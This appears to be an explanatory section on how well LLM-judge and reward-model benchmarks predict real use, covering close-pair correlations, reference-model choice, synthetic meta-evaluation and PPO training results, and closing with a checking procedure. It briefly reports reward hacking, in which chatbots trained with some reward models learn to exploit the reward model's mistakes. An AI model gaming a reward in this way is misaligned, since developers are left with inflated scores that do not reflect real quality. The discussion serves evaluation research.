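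Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, argue that this check is much easier than the evaluator's real task. The check ranks systems ranging from small, old models to the best available, while a developer usually compares variants of a single model. Papers that use AlpacaEval typically report improvements of about two points. Xu and colleagues therefore recalculated Kendall's tau using only pairs of systems whose scores differed by less than a set margin. Other researchers had proposed this method in 2022 for summarisation metrics.

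For length-controlled AlpacaEval, a version that corrects for the judge's preference for long answers, tau was 0.869 over all pairs. It fell to 0.730 for pairs less than ten points apart, 0.517 for pairs less than five points apart, and 0.196 for pairs less than two points apart. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.869 means that the evaluator and Arena order 93 percent of pairs the same way, and a tau of 0.196 means that they agree on 60 percent. Other evaluators had similar falls:

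| Evaluator | Tau, all pairs | Typical reported gain | Tau, pairs closer than that | Close pairs in Arena's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.869 | 2 points | 0.196 | 60% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.815 | 2 points | 0.319 | 66% |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 2 points | 0.207 | 60% |
| MixEval | 0.808 | 2 points | 0.384 | 69% |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | 2 points | 0.076 | 54% |
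| MT-Bench | 0.788 | 0.5 points | 0.349 | 67% |

#### Why widely spaced systems make validation easy

Suppose an evaluator's score for each system has a random error with a standard deviation of three points. If two systems are truly 20 points apart, the evaluator will almost never rank them in the wrong order. If they are two points apart, it will do so about 32 percent of the time. On a leaderboard that covers a wide range of quality, most pairs are far apart, so the overall correlation is high even if the evaluator often ranks close pairs wrongly.

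Any evaluator with some error will show a fall in tau, so a fall doesn't mean that the evaluator is unusually bad. But because of the fall, a correlation of 0.869 over a whole leaderboard is a poor reason to trust a gain of two points.

#### Few pairs and an imperfect ranking

One objection to the analysis is that few pairs of systems are so close, and Xu and colleagues don't report how many pairs the 0.196 is based on. With 100 pairs, the margin of error on the 60 percent would be about ten points, so the evaluator's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50 percent, which is chance, to 70 percent, which is still far below 93 percent.

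Published scores for WildBench, another evaluator, show that only 11 of the 210 pairs formed by 21 systems are less than two points apart. WildBench orders eight of the 11 as Arena does and reverses three, which gives the tau of 0.455 that Xu and colleagues call decent. Random guessing would get at least eight of 11 right about 11 percent of the time. MixEval-Hard reverses every pair less than 0.3 points apart, for a tau of −1, probably also because there are very few such pairs. Small numbers are a problem for ordinary rankings too. In Han and Kim's ranking of nine chatbots, the difference between a tau of 0.89 and one of 0.67 is the order of four of the 36 pairs.

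The other objection is that Arena's ranking may be wrong for close systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro are 0.3 points apart on WildBench, and their Arena ratings were 1268 and 1260. An eight-point lead means Claude should win about 51 percent of votes, so ranking Gemini first is hardly an error. But systems that are close on an evaluator aren't always close on Arena. Nemotron-4 340B and Yi-1.5 34B are 0.8 points apart on WildBench and 52 points apart on Arena. A fairer test would leave out pairs that are too close for the human votes to rank reliably.

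Xu and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have questioned whether Arena's votes are reliable. They answer that most of their data predates June 2023. However, the leaderboard they use to check AlpacaEval and WildBench is from May 2024.

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion, though it doesn't repeat the calculation. Most judges in *JudgeArena* had a Spearman correlation of only about 0.7 with the human ranking of 20 chatbots. The figures for AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are much higher, and *JudgeArena* attributes the difference to its chatbots being stronger and closer in quality. It also used a judge's verdicts to estimate the chatbots' Arena ratings, with an average error of 54 points. A lead of 54 points corresponds to winning 58 percent of votes, so such estimates can place a new system roughly but can't reliably order two versions of it.

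### The choice of reference model

An evaluator that compares systems against a single reference model can fail to separate two systems even if its judge is perfect. If the reference model beats both systems on every prompt, both score zero.

Xu and colleagues tested the effect of the reference model without any LLM judge, using about 55,000 public Arena votes on 64 models. For each of ten reference models, they ranked the models using only the votes that involved that reference model, then compared this ranking with the one from all the votes. Tau between the two rankings ranged from 0.40 to 0.58. It was lowest for GPT-4 Preview, AlpacaEval's standard reference model. GPT-4 Preview had more votes than each of the other nine, so a shortage of votes can't explain why its tau was lowest, though it may help explain why all ten values are low.

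*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with LLM judges. ("Anchor" here means a reference model, not an already rated text.) Five judges compared every pair of 22 systems on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0, making about 866,000 comparisons. The researchers checked how well the comparisons with a single reference model reproduced each judge's full ranking. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, tau was 0.957 when the reference was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-level model, and 0.818 when it was o3, the strongest. Very weak reference models also reproduced the rankings poorly.

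The researchers explain this by counting informative prompts. A prompt is informative about two systems if the judge gives them different verdicts against the reference model. On roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other system. With o3 as the reference, only 45 percent of comparisons were informative on average, compared with 61 percent for o3 Mini, the best reference model.

This also affects how many prompts an evaluator needs. Suppose one system does better than another on 55 percent of the informative prompts. A standard test needs 617 informative prompts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this. That means 1,372 prompts in total with o3 as the reference model and 1,012 with o3 Mini, both more than Arena-Hard has.

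The choice of reference model mattered about as much as the choice of judge. Switching from the worst reference model to the best raised the correlation with Arena's ranking by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge, while switching from the worst judge to the best raised it by 0.18 when the judges compared all pairs.

A better reference model doesn't solve the problem of close systems, however. Xu and colleagues tried 20 reference models with AlpacaEval and grouped them into four levels, from weak to strong. For systems less than two points apart, the average tau was between −0.01 and 0.14 at every level. WildBench averages the results from three reference models, which worked better on close pairs than using any one alone. But averaging requires three times as many comparisons, and the evidence for it comes from those 11 pairs. When Xu and colleagues divided AlpacaEval's usual number of comparisons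 among several reference models, tau for close pairs stayed below 0.1.

### Do synthetic sets rank evaluators as human labels do?

Another risk with sets of deliberately damaged texts, such as the SummEval rebuild, is that an evaluator may detect the planted damage well but agree poorly with people about ordinary texts. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026) measures this with *meta-correlation*, which compares the ranking of evaluators on a synthetic set with their ranking on a human-labelled one.

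They start with a reference text and ask a language model to damage it to one of six levels. These are the levels for question answering, with an invented answer to the question of who found cracks in a roof, and when:

| Level | Damage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, only a paraphrase | In early March, two city inspectors discovered them. |
| 1 | less precise wording | City inspectors found them in March. |
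| 2 | a missing detail | Inspectors found them. |
| 3 | a plausible wrong detail | Two city inspectors found them in early May. |
| 4 | a wrong main subject or object | Two lifeguards found them in early March. |
| 5 | a completely wrong answer | A swimmer noticed them last summer. |

Unlike in an error series, the model damages the original separately for each level, so the order of the levels depends on their definitions and is debatable in places. The level 2 answer above omits when the cracks were found, and some readers would consider that no better than a date two months off.

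The calculation has three steps:

1. For each evaluator, calculate the Spearman correlation between its scores and human ratings of real outputs.
2. For each evaluator, calculate the Spearman correlation between its scores and the damage levels, with the sign reversed so that less damage counts as better.
3. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the two lists of results.

With four invented evaluators, it looks like this:

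| Evaluator | Correlation with people | Correlation with damage levels |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The two rankings differ only in the order of A and B, so the meta-correlation is 0.8.

#### Results by task

Eigler and colleagues used 28 evaluators, which were four versions each of seven metrics such as BLEU, ROUGE and COMET. Three open models produced the damaged texts, with and without examples in the prompt. The meta-correlations varied enormously:

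| Human-labelled data | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Reading comprehension in English | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| News summaries | 0.04 | 0.83 |
| Translation, Czech to Ukrainian | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Translation, English to Czech | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Translation, English to Icelandic | 0.27 | 0.51 |

The method worked well for the local-knowledge questions, especially in Czech and Slovak. For summaries, the result depended on which model damaged them. Qwen 3 30B gave 0.83 with examples in its prompt, while Llama 3.3 70B gave as little as 0.04. Someone without human labels wouldn't know which of these sets to trust. Rewording the description of the damage mattered much less, at least for the Czech questions, where five versions gave similar results.

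For translation, the results mostly failed to carry over. The figures for Czech to Ukrainian are high partly because the standard ROUGE program discards Cyrillic letters. The ROUGE versions therefore score badly on both sets, which makes the two rankings of evaluators easier to match. Rankings of chatbots are also easier to match when the chatbots' scores are far apart.

Eigler and colleagues suggest that English to Czech was difficult because the translation systems were all good, and that a wider range of quality makes metrics easier to rank for languages with less training data. Their results don't fit this explanation well, because translation into Icelandic, Hausa and Zulu did about as badly as translation into Czech.

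Even the good results have two limits. First, many of the 28 evaluators are near-duplicates, so a high meta-correlation may mainly show that the synthetic set separates families of metrics. On the Czech questions, for example, the four versions of the metric chrF had correlations with human ratings between 0.66 and 0.67. Second, the meta-correlation reflects only the order of the evaluators, not how good they are. On the same questions, one version of BLEU had a correlation of 0.34 with human ratings but only 0.03 with the damage levels from the best generator.

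None of the 28 is an LLM judge, so the study can't show that the SummEval rebuild ranks LLM judges correctly. Eigler and colleagues warn that their method becomes circular if the model that damages the texts is also the judge. They also say that a new task or language may still need a small set of human labels to check the synthetic set. Variation between generators makes this check necessary wherever the results will guide a real choice.

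### Choosing the best of several answers

A service can use a reward model to pick the best of several candidate answers. Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model does this. They used Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak chatbot, to generate 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests. For each question, they then graded the answer that each of 113 reward models scored highest.

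The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average test result of its picks was 0.87. The benchmark's factuality part correlated most strongly. Its mathematics part predicted results in mathematics and programming especially well, so a user with one kind of task may learn more from the score on the matching part than from the average score.

The weak chatbot was a deliberate choice, because stronger ones got more of the 16 answers right. It then mattered less which answer a reward model picked, and the results separated the reward models less well. The 0.87 is good evidence that RewardBench 2 can identify bad reward models. But because the chatbot was weak and the 113 reward models varied widely in quality, it probably overstates how useful the benchmark is for choosing between two good reward models for a strong chatbot.

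### Training a chatbot

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train the same chatbot with PPO, a method in which the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training adjusts the chatbot to score higher. Before training, the chatbot averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The results depended on whether the reward model suited the chatbot:

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Picking from 16 answers | After PPO |
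|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family as the chatbot, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but poor reward models | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same family, different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from a different chatbot | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The last two columns average different sets of tests, so they are comparable only from row to row.

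A very low benchmark score predicted bad training results, but above about 50 the score made no visible difference. Among the nine well-matched reward models, the score's correlation with the result after PPO was −0.26, which is no evidence of a link with so few models. Its correlation with how well they picked answers was still 0.72. The three reward models built from a different chatbot, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking answers, but training with them hardly improved the chatbot being trained.

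Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with RewardBench, RM-Bench and another benchmark, so the fault isn't specific to RewardBench 2. They recommend that developers use a high-scoring reward model's training recipe on a model from their own chatbot's family, instead of using the published reward model. The experiment covers only one chatbot. They also report results for the best version saved during each training run, which may hide differences between reward models, because a run that later got worse is still scored at its best point.

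#### Newer results

Several papers from 2026 also found that a reward model's benchmark accuracy is a weak guide to how well it works in training. *R-Align* (2026) compared reward models' accuracy on three benchmarks with the quality of the chatbots trained with them, and found correlations between 0.22 and 0.38. On one of the benchmarks, HelpSteer3, all the accuracies were between 73 and 76 percent, so a weak correlation is unsurprising. A stricter score, which also requires the reward model's reasons to be right, had a correlation of 0.95 with chatbot quality.

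*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes three reward models that were about equally good at picking answers. When researchers used them for PPO, the chatbots trained with two of them soon got worse because of reward hacking, in which a chatbot learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Picking answers and training have different requirements, perhaps partly because a reward model that picks from 16 answers scores only what the chatbot would normally write, while training pushes the chatbot towards answers the reward model overrates.

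Some errors also do more damage than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that accuracy measures that account for the harm of each error predicted training results better than plain accuracy. The trend was similar when the researchers calculated accuracy on RewardBench 2.

Matching the test set to the use helps, but perhaps not much. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. Its ranking of reward models had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with how they ranked when used to pick answers, and 0.37 with how they ranked when used in PPO. These correlations were higher than those of two other personalised test sets, which were between 0.03 and 0.14, but still too weak to decide which reward model to use.

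### A procedure for checking the link to use

1. **State the intended use.** Write down the decision that the judge will support, the systems it will assess, and the languages and fields. *JudgeArena* checks judges separately in each language, and by default excludes three in which their agreement with human votes might be no better than chance.
2. **Match the size of the quality differences.** Look at past comparisons to see how far apart the texts or systems usually are, and choose test pairs with similar gaps. Report the judge's accuracy separately for small and large gaps, with the number of pairs in each group.
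3. **Choose the comparison carefully.** Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing two or three systems directly, which needs no more comparisons than an outside reference model. To test a change to an existing system, use the old version as the reference. For a longer ranking, choose a reference model from the middle of the group, and try it on about ten prompts first to see how many are informative.
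4. **Hold out a sample from the real use.** Have people label it without seeing any judge's verdicts, and don't use it to tune prompts. The sample size depends on how often the judges differ. Suppose that, on the items where exactly one of two judges is right, the better judge is right 60 percent of the time. Detecting this takes about 153 such items. If they make up a quarter of the sample, about 610 items need labels.
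5. **Compare the rankings of the judges.** Run several judges on both the benchmark and the held-out sample, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. Repeat this without the obviously bad judges, since they can make a useless benchmark look predictive.
6. **Calculate the cost of a wrong choice.** *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* uses *regret*, the percentage of the best available improvement that is lost by choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy. In the PPO experiment by Malik and colleagues, the best reward model raised the chatbot's average by 6.6 points and the one with the highest benchmark score raised it by 0.4, a regret of 94 percent. Among the nine well-matched reward models, the regret was only 14 percent.
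7. **Try a small training run if the judge will train a model.** Continue past the best result, to see whether the chatbot starts to exploit the judge.
8. **Repeat the check when the systems improve.** As the gaps between systems shrink and their errors become subtler, an old result may no longer apply.
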